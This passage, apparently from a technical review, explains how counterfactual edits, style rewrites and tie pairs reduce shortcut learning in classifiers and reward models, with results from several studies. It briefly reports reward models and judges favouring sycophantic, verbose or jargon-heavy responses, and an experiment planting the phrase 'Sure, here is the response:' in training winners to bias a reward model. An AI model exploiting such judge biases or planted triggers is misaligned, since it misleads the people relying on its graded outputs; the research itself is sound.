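Of the 40 texts, 11 plain ones are approved and 11 rejected, while 9 heavy ones are approved and 9 rejected. The sentence rule is right about 15 of the 20 originals but only 5 of the 20 edits, which makes 20 of 40 overall.

This works for every feature the edits leave unchanged, including features the teacher has never thought of. Adding 20 ordinary answers instead would help less, because about two in 1,000 irrelevant features still agree or disagree with at least three quarters of 40 ordinary verdicts by chance. With 20 labels and 20 edits, none of the unchanged features do. Edits also remove correlations that come from the source of the texts, while more answers from the same students would reproduce them.

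The judge needs to train on both the original and the edited version of each text, though. In the edited reviews alone, the old correlations are reversed, so "horror" is a sign of praise. After training only on edited reviews, a linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, classified 91.2% of edited reviews correctly but only 58.3% of originals.

A judge could also learn to recognise edited texts and apply the shortcut in reverse to them. Kaushik and colleagues raised this worry and found that BERT could tell edited reviews from originals 77.3% of the time. A judge that spotted the teacher's edits equally well could use the sentence rule on apparent originals and the opposite rule on apparent edits, and it would be right on about 64% of the 40 texts (0.773 × 0.75 + 0.227 × 0.25). This shortcut is weaker than the original and more complicated to learn. On inference pairs, BERT was little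 better at spotting edits than it would have been by always giving the more common answer.

### Results on film reviews

The gains on edited reviews were large, especially for the linear model. Each figure below is the percentage of test reviews that a model labelled correctly:

| Training reviews | Linear model, originals | Linear model, edits | BERT, originals | BERT, edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
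| 1,707 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,707 originals and their edits | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| About 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 originals and 1,707 edits | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

The second and third rows are the fair comparison because their training sets are the same size. Replacing half the originals with edits lowered the linear model's accuracy by 1.4 points on ordinary reviews and raised it by 33 points on edited ones. BERT had less room to improve, since it already classified most edited reviews correctly. Even models trained on 19,000 originals did worse on edited reviews than models whose training set included 1,707 edits.

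However, scores on edited reviews overstate how well this method works. The same pool of workers, following the same instructions, wrote the edits for both training and testing, so a model may partly learn how these people edit. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) found that training on human edits gave the best scores on human-edited tests, while training on machine-made examples, which were rewritten more loosely, gave better scores on most reviews from other sources. It suggests that human edits did best on the human-edited tests because the training and test edits resemble each other.

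Kaushik and colleagues therefore also tested their models out of distribution, on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews of businesses. Here both training sets held about 3,400 reviews:

| Test | Linear model, originals only | Linear model, half edits | BERT, originals only | BERT, half edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 74.7 | 77.1 | 80.0 | 85.1 |
| Twitter | 61.2 | 66.5 | 79.3 | 82.9 |
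| Yelp | 81.8 | 87.6 | 85.3 | 89.4 |

Across five kinds of model and three tests, edits helped in 14 of 15 comparisons. Some of these gains were inflated because the test sets contained unequal numbers of favourable and unfavourable texts. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) balanced the test sets and repeated the comparison with four kinds of model. Edits still helped in all 12 comparisons, but the gain on Yelp for naive Bayes, another simple word-counting classifier, fell from 12.1 points to 4.0. In *CREST* (2023), adding the same kind of human-written edits improved a different model on all the out-of-distribution sentiment tests.

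The 2020 follow-up also tested four programs, published between 2017 and 2020, that turn favourable reviews into unfavourable ones and vice versa. Human edits beat all four on every test with every model. In 40 of 48 comparisons, adding the automatic edits worked less well than adding the same number of original reviews. So reversing the label is not enough if the rewrite is clumsy.

### Why a model that reads badly relies on style

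The follow-up explains these gains with a small linear model. Let z be a common cause, such as the course that some of the students took. It improves both the content of an answer, x₁, and the plainness of its prose, x₂, but only the content affects the verdict, y:

x₁ = z + u₁, x₂ = z + u₂, y = x₁ + u₃.

Suppose z and the u terms are independent and each have variance 1, though the paper allows other values. A judge that measures x₁ exactly and fits a weighted sum to the verdicts by least squares gives content a weight of 1 and style a weight of 0. Style gets no weight even though it correlates with the verdict, because it doesn't improve the prediction once content is known.

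Now suppose the judge sees content only through random error with variance v. The least-squares weights become

content: 3 / (3 + 2v), style: v / (3 + 2v).

Content gets a weight of 0.6 and style 0.2 when v = 1, but each gets a third when v = 3. Style becomes useful because it carries information about z, and so about the part of x₁ that the judge does not measure.

A text has no measurement error, but a model represents its meaning imperfectly, especially after training on few examples. Kaushik and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect to measurement error. Their argument fits the teacher's problem, where style is much easier to measure than content. Edits remove the link between style and verdict because every value of x₂ then occurs with both verdicts, so the weight on style falls to zero however large v is.

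They also consider a second case, where the label comes first and causes the words, as when a reviewer's opinion shapes the review. In that case, a model gives some weight to style even if it reads the text without error, and edits again remove the reason for this. They call the whole analysis speculative, but they could test one of its predictions. If the words that editors change are the ones that carry the content, replacing them with random words in the training reviews should make a model perform worse on new kinds of text. Replacing the other words should do less harm, or even help.

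Both halves of the prediction held. Replacing all the edited words lowered the linear model's accuracy on Yelp from 79.9% to 51.5%, and BERT's from 83.7% to 52.3%. Replacing all the unedited words instead raised the linear model's accuracy to 81.4% and lowered BERT's only to 70.1%. Unedited words make up most of a review, so replacing them all leaves BERT little ordinary language to learn from. Replacing 10% to 30% of the unedited words raised BERT's accuracy slightly, to about 85%.

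The same experiment shows how strong the shortcut in film reviews is. After training without the edited words, the linear model labelled only 17.1% of the edited test reviews correctly, because the remaining words nearly always pointed to the review's original label.

### Inference models gain much less

On inference, training on edits again improved accuracy on edited tests. When workers had rewritten the premise, BERT scored 44.6% after training on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs and 64.6% after training on 8,300 pairs that included edits. Edits also weakened SNLI's hypothesis-only shortcut, because each original hypothesis now appears with three different premises, each with a different label. The network that had scored 69% without seeing the premises scored 44.0% after training on originals with their edits and 32.4%, about the same as guessing, after training on edits alone.

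The model trained with edits did worse on ordinary pairs, scoring 73.5% against 77.8% for the model trained on the same number of ordinary pairs. Huang and colleagues then tested whether the edits helped on pairs from MNLI, which has the same three labels as SNLI but takes its premises from ten sources, while SNLI uses only descriptions of scenes. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 pairs with edits, on five random samples of 8,300 ordinary pairs, and on the 1,700 originals alone.

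Adding edits to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy on MNLI, but adding ordinary pairs improved it just as much. Khashabi and colleagues had already found something similar for questions about a passage. On the test with phrases like "and false is not true", the model trained with the 6,600 edits did worse even than the one trained on the originals alone.

Huang and colleagues link the lack of improvement to the limited variety of the edited data. An edited sentence repeats most of its original, so it adds few new words or phrases. The set with edits contained 4,800 different words and 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 6,200 and 60,200 in an ordinary set of the same size.

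Low variety cannot be the whole explanation, since edited film reviews also repeat their originals and still helped on Amazon and Yelp. A more likely explanation is that edits to reviews change more of the content. *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2021) used word lists to classify the edits. In film reviews, 98% of edits changed a word expressing approval or disapproval, 75% changed a negation and 39% changed a hedge such as "perhaps". Editors have to change many things to reverse a long review, but they can often change the label of a short inference sentence by swapping a single noun or verb.

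### What happens when edits are incomplete

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show why it matters how much of the content the edits change. They analyze a linear judge with unlimited training data. Under their simplest assumptions, the argument needs only two numbers for each text, a content score c and a style score s.

Each text has a verdict y, which is +1 (approve) or −1 (reject) equally often. In the training texts, the two scores are c = y + noise and s = y + noise, where the noise terms are independent and have variance 1. In later texts, c still follows the verdict, but s may not.

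**Training without edits.** Each score has variance 2 and a covariance of 1 with the verdict, and the two scores have a covariance of 1 with each other. The least-squares weights therefore satisfy

2w_c + w_s = 1 and w_c + 2w_s = 1,

so both are 1/3. Nothing in the data distinguishes content from style, and the judge relies equally on each.

**Complete edits.** A complete edit reverses the verdict and moves the content score to the other side, but leaves the style score unchanged. Over originals and edits together, style has no covariance with the verdict or the content, so its weight is zero and the content weight is 1/2. Joshi and He call this solution robust because it still works when style no longer correlates with the verdict.

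**Incomplete edits.** The content can be split into a part that the editor changes, c₁, and a part that she leaves unchanged, c₂. If a is the edited part's share of the squared signal, then c₁ = a·y + noise with variance a, and c₂ = (1 − a)·y + noise with variance 1 − a. Because the edits reverse only c₁, c₂ now occurs equally often with both verdicts in the training data, as style does. The judge therefore gives c₂ and style zero weight, and gives c₁ a weight of 1/(1 + a).

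**The error.** Joshi and He measure how far each judge's scores are from the robust judge's on test texts where style is unrelated to the verdict, using the average squared difference. Without edits the difference is c/2 − (c + s)/3, or c/6 − s/3. On these texts c² averages 2 and s² averages 1, so the error is 2/36 + 1/9 = 1/6, or about 0.17. With incomplete edits the difference is (c₁ + c₂)/2 − c₁/(1 + a). The averages of c₁², c₂² and c₁c₂ are a(1 + a), (1 − a)(2 − a) and a(1 − a). Substituting them gives

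error = (1 − a) / (2(1 + a)).

The table adds the share of correct verdicts under the same assumptions, counting a positive score as approval.

| Training set | Error | Correct verdicts when style is unrelated | Correct verdicts when style still tracks the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 0.17 | 76% | 92% |
| Edits to a quarter of the signal | 0.30 | 69% | 69% |
| Edits to half of it | 0.17 | 76% | 76% |
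| Edits to nine tenths | 0.03 | 83% | 83% |
| Complete edits | 0 | 84% | 84% |

Edits that cover less than half of the squared signal make the judge worse than it would be with no edits. The paper gives a higher threshold, 0.767, because its appendix treats the edited and unedited content as uncorrelated on the test texts. They are correlated, since both vary with the verdict, and accounting for this lowers the threshold to 0.5. Incomplete edits can still do harm, but less than the printed figure implies.

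The last column shows that even perfect edits reduce accuracy when style still tracks the verdict, because the judge learns to ignore a useful cue. A teacher who cares only about accuracy and will only ever mark answers from the same students might reasonably keep the shortcut.

### Tests across edit types

Real sentences have no content score, so Joshi and He sorted the inference edits by what the editor had done. Some edits only inserted words, while others replaced single words, replaced a whole phrase, or changed a negation or a quantity. They trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and 700 edits of one type, then tested it on every type. For comparison, they trained it on 1,400 ordinary pairs.

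| Training set | Tested on insertions | Word replacements | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 74.9 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Insertions | 79.3 | 67.8 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Word replacements | 68.6 | 79.7 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Phrase replacements | 76.4 | 77.1 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

A model trained on insertions did well on insertions but lost between 6 and 14 points on the other four types of edit. The largest drop was on negation, and it is the least certain because that test has only 80 examples, but the overall pattern matches the linear model's prediction. Phrase replacement did the least damage, probably because it covers many kinds of change.

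The harm largely disappeared in another experiment, where edits made up only 10% of the 7,000 training examples. The model trained with insertions scored 80.4% on word replacements, the model trained without insertions scored 79.9%, and both scored 77.3% on negation. The ordinary examples probably kept the model from depending on one kind of change. For yes/no questions about a passage, training on one type of edit sometimes helped with others even at a similar proportion. For example, single-word replacements improved accuracy on all five types tested.

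Joshi and He also found that variety helped on texts from other sources. Accuracy on MNLI rose as they included more types of edit in a training set fixed at 1,400 examples. When they varied the size of the training set, edits beat ordinary pairs only below about 2,000 examples, and ordinary pairs did better after that. Additional ordinary pairs keep bringing in new kinds of content, whereas editors tend to repeat the same few changes.

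This is mildly encouraging for the teacher, whose training set is far smaller than 2,000. But her judge would be much stronger than the models in these experiments, which may make edits less useful. BERT's accuracy on MNLI was 60.2% with edits and 59.7% without. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, scored 70.0% with edits and 73.8% without. Joshi and He suggest that models with better pretraining can already learn from ordinary examples what the edits would teach them. However, two small models from 2018 and 2019 are weak evidence for a trend, and neither was trained on just a few dozen labels.

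### New shortcuts from the edits themselves

The balancing argument covers only the words that editors leave alone, so the words they add and remove can still become shortcuts. Adding "not" or "no" is often the easiest way to make a hypothesis contradict its premise. Negation already predicted contradiction in SNLI, and Joshi and He found that the edits strengthened the association. On MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained a negation but did not contradict the premise, models were 63.3% accurate after training on ordinary pairs and 55.7% accurate after training on edits. On the "and false is not true" test, the accuracies were 57.5% and 49.6%, respectively.

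The edits also strengthened a second association in the data. In SNLI, when nearly all the words of a hypothesis also occur in the premise, the label is usually entailment, and this was true even more often among the edited pairs. It is unclear whether this made the models worse, because models trained with and without the edits both scored below 10% on the standard test for this shortcut, which is too low to reveal a difference.

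### Sexism and hate speech

Judging whether a post is sexist or hateful is closer to the teacher's task than judging a film review, because it depends on what somebody says about other people. In the 2021 study, Sen and colleagues replaced part of the training data with edited texts, without changing its size, and used only unedited texts in the main tests. They scored models by macro F1, which accounts for both false alarms and misses and weights the two classes equally. For BERT on sexism, the edits lowered the score from 0.84 to 0.81 on posts from the same source as the training data and raised it from 0.56 to 0.66 on posts from another source. Sentiment and hate speech showed the same pattern with smaller gains, as one would expect from the last two columns of the linear model's table.

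The study also tests robustness to style by using a program to replace words with synonyms. Sen and colleagues conclude that models trained with edits held up as well as those trained without them. That is true for sentiment and sexism, but BERT's score on hate speech fell by 8 points if it was trained with edits and by only 2 if it wasn't. Training on edits that change the content therefore did not reliably make the model more robust to changes in wording alone.

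To see what the models had learned, the researchers looked at the words with the largest weights in their linear models. In models trained without edits, these included "script" for sentiment and "football" for sexism. In models trained with edits, more of them were emotional words and words for women and men. The gendered words are not clearly an improvement, because a word such as "female" does not make a post sexist. People changed a gendered word in 79% of the sexism edits. One edit turned a claim that females should not commentate on sport into the same claim about AI. All the sexism edits turned sexist posts into harmless ones, so a gendered word often disappeared when the label changed to harmless.

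Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, tested what follows from this. They collected posts that mention women or minorities, some abusive and some harmless, and added HateCheck, a set of short test sentences that includes many innocent uses of such words. The results for BERT were:

| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged, without edits | Harmless posts flagged, with edits | Abusive posts caught, without edits | Abusive posts caught, with edits |
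|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, real posts | 16% | 37% | 36% | 67% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 43% | 59% |
| Hate speech, real posts | 36% | 43% | 56% | 76% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 65% | 87% |

On real posts, the models trained with edits flagged more abusive and non-abusive posts, but the increase was larger for abusive posts, so the models had become better at telling the two apart. On HateCheck's sexism sentences, the rates of correct flags and false alarms rose by about the same amount, so the model had mostly become more likely to flag any sentence about women.

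Hate speech on HateCheck is the exception, and it supports the case for varied edits. Only 23% of the hate speech edits changed an identity word, while 55% changed an emotional one. The edits helped BERT correctly classify some warm statements about minorities, such as one by somebody who adores Muslims. When Sen and colleagues trained models on a single kind of edit, changes to identity or gendered words led to the most false alarms on HateCheck. For hate speech, mixing these edits with other kinds reduced the false alarms without lowering the overall score.

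### Writing edits for the ethics judge

The teacher's first counterfactual edit changed "she should tell the son" to "she need not tell the son". This is a good edit, so the teacher may be tempted to use it everywhere.

Suppose "not" appears in half of the answers she approved and half of those she rejected, so at first it doesn't help predict her verdict. She turns all ten approved answers into rejected ones by inserting a "not", and all ten rejected answers into approved ones by adding a clause about the person they had left out. Now 15 of the 20 rejected texts contain "not", compared with 10 of the 20 approved ones. Rejecting every text that contains "not" gives the right verdict on 25 of the 40, while the sentence rule has dropped to 20 of 40. The judge therefore has a better shortcut available than the one she set out to remove. In the ten pairs she made by inserting "not", the added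 "not" is the only difference between the good answer and the bad one.

A judge that learned this rule would reject "She should not lie to him, because his son would have to keep up the story", which considers both people. It would approve "She may say his son is on the way, and what the son makes of it is his own problem."

She can avoid this by reversing her verdict in several ways:

| What she changes | The new second sentence |
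|---|---|
| Adds a negation | "But she need not tell the son, who has to live with the lie." |
| Replaces the person | "But she should tell the ward clerk, who has to keep the notes." |
| Weakens the duty | "But she can tell the son if she has time." |
| Removes the consideration | (She deletes the sentence.) |

The prose stays plain in all of them, and the son's interests lose out each time. But each method adds its own pattern to the edits. If she always replaces the son with somebody else, the judge may learn to approve any answer that mentions a son, just as the sexism models learned to react to words for women. If she always deletes text, the rejected answers become shorter, and length becomes a shortcut.

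She therefore needs edits in which the same surface features go with the opposite verdict. She can turn a rejected answer into an approved one by adding "She should not leave the son to find out for himself", and another by cutting a callous remark, making the shorter version the better one. Afterwards, she can list the words she added and removed and count how often each goes with approval. This takes a few minutes for 20 pairs and would have exposed the problem with "not". The count will not reveal kinds of content she never edited, such as whether an answer considers the other patients on the ward. The judge would treat that consideration as irrelevant, just as it would sentence length.

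## Can language models write the counterfactuals, and do these correct preference judges?

The teacher can write 20 edits in an afternoon, but a reward model trained on thousands of preference pairs may need hundreds. Current language models can write fluent edits, but it is less certain that these edits make the intended change, or that training a judge on them brings it closer to human preferences.

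### From antonym swaps to prompted models

The first programs for writing counterfactuals followed fixed rules. Wang and Culotta (2021) swapped words for their antonyms, and others looked words up in sentiment dictionaries. Such rules can turn "a good film" into "a bad film", but they can't edit the teacher's answers, because swapping in antonyms can't turn an answer that shows concern for the dying man's son into one that neglects him. *NeuroCounterfactuals* instead steered a language model towards the opposite sentiment while making it keep the main subjects of the original review. CORE, another system from 2022, searched a collection of texts for passages that pointed to the opposite label and gave them to GPT-3 to use in its edits.

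Most later methods prompt a capable language model to write the counterfactuals. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested which kinds of word mattered by deleting all the verbs from the training texts, then all the nouns, and so on, and measuring how far a classifier's accuracy fell. It then prompted a language model to reverse the label by changing a few verbs, nouns or adjectives. A review that called an inexpensive chili "good, and well worth the buy" became one that called it "not great, and not worth the buy". This edit reversed the label by adding "not" twice, and the same kind of edit would have given the teacher's judge a new shortcut.

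They trained RoBERTa-large on the film reviews from Kaushik and colleagues' study, with several kinds of added text. The last column averages four other sources (Yelp, tweets, food reviews and a second set of film reviews):

| Added to the originals | Original reviews | Human-edited reviews | Other sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 92.3 | 85.6 |
| Random word changes, same label | 93.6 | 93.7 | 90.4 |
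| Human edits | 93.2 | 95.5 | 88.9 |
| CORE edits | 91.7 | 95.2 | 89.9 |
| Prompted edits (SALAD) | 93.8 | 95.9 | 92.2 |

Machine edits did at least as well as human ones here. But so did random synonym replacements, word swaps and deletions, which don't reverse the label, so much of the gain on other sources may come from extra variety rather than the changed labels. SALAD's lead is also hard to interpret, because SALAD changed the training method as well as the edits. It pulled the model's representation of each review towards a copy with some minor words blanked out and pushed it away from the counterfactual.

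Reversing the label mattered much more for sexist posts. On human-edited posts, accuracy was 49.2% with no additions, 37.7% with random word changes, 88.5% with SALAD and 91.8% with human edits. On tweets from another source, all four scores were between 81% and 83.4%.

### Did the label really change?

If a counterfactual edit fails to change the correct label, it becomes a mislabelled example. Most researchers use a model to catch these failures, and report the share of edits that it labels differently from the original. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found in *Truth or Twist?* that this share depends heavily on which model checks the edits. Five open models edited news articles, film reviews and SNLI pairs by two methods. Fifteen models checked the edits, and 90 people labelled a sample of 45 edits for each combination of method, editing model and dataset.

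The results for one of the writers, Llama-3 70B, show how far apart the checkers were:

| Checker | News articles changed | Film reviews changed | SNLI pairs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 42% | 100% |
| Llama-3 70B itself | 63% | 86% | 84% |
| Phi-4, an unrelated model | 64% | 85% | 77% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the task | 43% | 79% | 63% |

(The paper lists only the gaps between people and checkers. It describes them as checker minus people, but that would put some rates above 100%, so the table reads them the other way round.)

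On film reviews, three quite different checkers all accepted about four in five edits, while people accepted fewer than half. On SNLI, the checkers were instead too strict, so no fixed adjustment could correct both errors.

Wang and colleagues counted how often each type of checker came closest to the human rate and how often it was furthest away. Models that were unrelated to the writer and not fine-tuned on the task did best, coming closest about twice as often as they were furthest away. Fine-tuned classifiers did worst, although they were generally the most accurate on ordinary texts. The researchers suspect contamination from the training data. A fine-tuned checker may also have learned the shortcuts that the edits are meant to break. Even the best checkers missed the human rate by an average of 22.8 points, and the researchers conclude that people need to stay involved.

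The human figures are rough. With 45 edits, a rate of 42% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the annotators agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). It is therefore surprising that people gave all ten combinations of writer and method a perfect score on SNLI. The measure also counts any change of label as a success, so an edit meant to produce a contradiction passes if it produces a neutral pair. Because the study compares overall rates, a checker could match the human rate while passing different edits.

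Invalid edits don't bring back the original shortcut, because edits that leave the prose style alone still keep plain sentences equally common under both assigned verdicts. But they do weaken the evidence that the verdict depends on content. If only 42% of the edits to the teacher's 20 answers reverse her verdict, her standard agrees with about 28 of the 40 labels instead of all 40. The careless "not" rule from the previous section agreed with 25. Training on these labels would then do little to make a judge learn her standard rather than the easier rule, so the teacher needs to read every edit and discard those that don't reverse her verdict.

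### Valid arguments that look like fallacies

Generated pairs have helped on a task close to hers, which is detecting bad reasoning. CoCoLoFa is a dataset of 7,706 news comments labelled for eight common fallacies. In *Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Singh (2026) noticed that models trained on this dataset flagged sound arguments as fallacious when they contained words such as "therefore" or had an authoritative tone. He had GPT-4 write 703 pairs of arguments, each with one valid and one fallacious version, and checked them all by hand. In one pair, a man who hasn't eaten in 12 hours is "probably hungry" in the valid version and "must be a terrible guitar player" in the other. Two raters who separately labelled 50 of the pairs agreed on 84% of the arguments.

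Singh tested the results on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of them valid. About 60% of the valid ones contained a phrase that might set off a false alarm, such as "experts say". He also tried two Llama models with different prompts:

| Detector | Valid arguments flagged | Fallacies missed |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, news comments only | 64.0% | 16.0% |
| DeBERTa, with the 703 pairs | 36.0% | 0.0% |
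| DeBERTa, with each pair used three times | 26.7% | 4.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, short instructions | 9.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, four examples | 20.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain question | 54.0% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, short instructions | 18.7% | 1.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, four examples | 34.0% | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, plain question | 74.0% | 0.0% |

Training on the pairs cut false alarms by more than half, while the F1 score on ordinary news comments barely changed (86.2 to 86.6). The reduction is large, but it comes from one training run per model, and Singh didn't train a comparison model on the same number of extra unpaired arguments. The pairs may also introduce a new shortcut, since in both of the pairs he prints, the fallacious version contains "must" and the valid one doesn't. The detector still accepted subtler fallacies such as appeals to pity, which fits the earlier finding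 about incomplete edits.

The Llama results are more relevant to a few-shot judge. When its prompt briefly defined "valid" and "fallacy", an 8-billion-parameter model with no training on the task raised about a third as many false alarms as the best DeBERTa detector. Singh stresses how badly the same model did when the prompt simply asked whether the argument had a fallacy. That is a fair objection if members of the public write the prompts, but the teacher writes her own. Both Llama models also raised more false alarms with four labelled examples than with the short instructions alone. Other differences between the prompts could explain this, but it suggests she should state her standard in words before relying on examples to convey it.

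### Five style biases in preference judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues used generated pairs to correct reward models directly. They studied five features of machine-written text:

| Feature | What the altered response does |
|---|---|
| Length | Says the same thing in more words |
| Structure | Turns prose into a list |
| Jargon | Replaces plain terms with technical ones |
| Sycophancy | Agrees with and praises the user |
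| Vagueness | Makes many broad claims instead of a few specific ones |

They first measured the biases of four reward models on pairs that differed mainly in one feature, built by the double-rewriting method of RATE. On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and on more than half for jargon and vagueness. The models scored the longer response higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. The disagreement was smallest for lists, which the models chose 89.5% of the time and people about as often. Three commercial models used as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) had a different bias. They chose the sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

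To correct a bias, Bharadwaj and colleagues searched the reward models' training data for preference pairs in which neither response had the feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, then paired this rewrite with the original preferred response, which was still labeled as the better one. For the teacher, this would mean taking a plain answer that she had rejected for ignoring the son, rewriting it in heavy prose, and training the judge to still prefer the answer she chose. The researchers made 500 to 1,000 such pairs for each feature, supplemented those for structure and jargon with 250 ordinary examples from Chatbot Arena, and fine-tuned the reward models with LoRA.

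| Feature | Change in preference for it (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |

Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' and people's rates of preference halved, from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Overall accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, hardly changed. Nearly all the improvement came from jargon and vagueness. Miscalibration rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The intervals for both rises include zero, as does the interval for the fall for length. These intervals are probably too wide, because they don't account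 for both scores coming from the same pairs.

The human votes on length were also close to noise. Bharadwaj and colleagues report 71.9% agreement, counting a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two thirds, which implies that the three raters were unanimous on only about one pair in six. No judge could match majority votes this noisy very closely, so the small change in miscalibration for length is weak evidence of whether the correction worked.

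### Overcorrection

The rises for structure and sycophancy occurred because training weakened the reward models' preferences for both, which moved the models away from human preferences. Before the correction, the models favored lists about as much as people did and favored sycophancy less than people did.

The way the pairs are built makes this likely. In every new pair, the feature belongs to the loser, so the judge learns that the feature is bad, when it should learn that the feature is irrelevant. Suppose that N training pairs have a list on one side only, and that the list wins in a share p of them. Adding m pairs in which it loses lowers the share to pN/(N + m), which reaches one half when

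m = (2p − 1)N.

At the 65.5% win rate for lists mentioned earlier, 31 new pairs would balance every 100 old ones. Adding more than that would make a list a sign of a bad response. For jargon, which won 54.4% of the time, nine would be enough. The researchers instead fine-tuned finished models on sets made up mostly or entirely of new pairs. The training was light enough that the models still chose the list about 80% of the time, but the method had no way to stop the training at the right point.

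Balance may also be the wrong target, since some lists do make a response better. An improved layout might even turn a narrow loser into a winner, which would make the new pair's label false. This is the same validity problem, but it is easier to miss because nobody intended the label to change.

The teacher can guard against overcorrection in two ways. Before correcting the judge, she can measure its bias by comparing its choices with her own on a few dozen style edits, and leave alone any preference she shares. She can also balance the training pairs, so that for each pair where a considerate answer in plain prose beats a callous one in heavy prose, there is another where a considerate answer in heavy prose beats a callous one in plain prose.

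### Teaching a judge when two answers are equal

A judge can also learn from ties. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds training pairs without rewriting any responses. For each prompt and its two responses, it borrows four responses from two other prompts. Both of the prompt's own responses count as better than each borrowed one, because the borrowed ones are off topic, and any two borrowed responses count as a tie. This adds eight wins and six ties for every original pair.

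The new pairs weaken shortcuts such as plain prose, which might appear in 80% of winners and 30% of losers, a gap of 50 points. In the eight new pairs, former winners and former losers are equally common on both sides. With the original pair included, the winning side has five former winners and four former losers, and the losing side has the reverse. Plain prose then appears in 57.8% of winning responses and 52.2% of losing ones, a gap of less than six points. Like content edits, the new pairs also reduce the gap for features that nobody has thought of.

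Liu and colleagues generated the new pairs from 700,000 original preference pairs, sampled half of the new ones, and kept those that an ordinary reward model got clearly wrong. They then trained a second model on the combined 2.4 million pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench was 84.2%, against 80.6% for the first model. It scored 14 points higher on hard chat questions and five higher on safety, but four lower on reasoning. In a separate test, they added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the winning responses in the training data. An ordinary reward model trained on this data favoured responses that began with the phrase, while a model trained with the new pairs as well did so much less. The ties seem to have contributed little, since chatbots trained with the help of the reward model did about as well when the researchers left the ties out.

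A limitation for the teacher is that the method treats anything a judge can detect without reading the prompt as an artefact. That includes length and lists, but it may also include some of what she values. For example, a judge can often tell that an answer weighs everyone's interests without reading the dilemma. Pairing answers with the wrong questions would mainly teach the judge to check that an answer is on topic.

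Crome, from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, adds content edits. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then rewrites responses to make one quality better or worse. The improved version beats the other. The two versions often differ in style as well, for instance because the worse one is shorter. Crome therefore also presents the same two responses under an unrelated question, where neither is any use, and labels them a tie. The penalty on a tie is

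−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) turns it into a probability of winning. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. This would help with the teacher's edits that delete the sentence about the son and so make the worse answer shorter. Under a question about whether a shopkeeper may overcharge tourists, the two versions should tie, so the judge can't simply learn to prefer the longer one.

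Srivastava and colleagues trained three versions of Gemma-2-9B on the same preference data:

| RewardBench category | Ordinary training | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.9 | 97.1 | 97.5 |
| Hard chat | 63.6 | 71.1 | 72.3 |
| Safety | 77.5 | 74.7 | 87.1 |
| Reasoning | 85.9 | 87.3 | 94.4 |
| Average | 81.2 | 82.5 | 87.8 |

With another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, Crome's average gain over RRM was smaller (83.2 against 82.0), and it did three points worse than RRM on hard chat. The researchers also used reWordBench, which repeats RewardBench with paraphrases, irrelevant additions and other changes that shouldn't affect the verdict. Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of change, but its accuracy still fell by 19.8% from the original benchmark to the altered one, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Most of its advantage on altered texts therefore comes from being a better judge in general,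 and only a little from being less sensitive to the changes.

Every version of Crome that added ties to the content edits did better than the version with content edits alone. This fits Sen and colleagues' finding that content edits don't reliably protect a model against changes in wording. Ties between answers placed under unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench. On reWordBench, the best ties came from rewriting the losing response to match the winner's content while keeping its own style. The teacher could do this by taking a rejected answer written in heavy prose, repairing its argument but not its style, and approving it alongside a plain answer that makes the same points. Srivastava and colleagues also tried paraphrases, but warn that a paraphrase may accidentally change the content.

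Crome relies on a language model to choose which qualities matter, which is reasonable for accuracy or relevance. For a standard as particular as the teacher's, she would have to list the qualities herself, or the judge would learn the language model's criteria for a good moral argument instead of hers.

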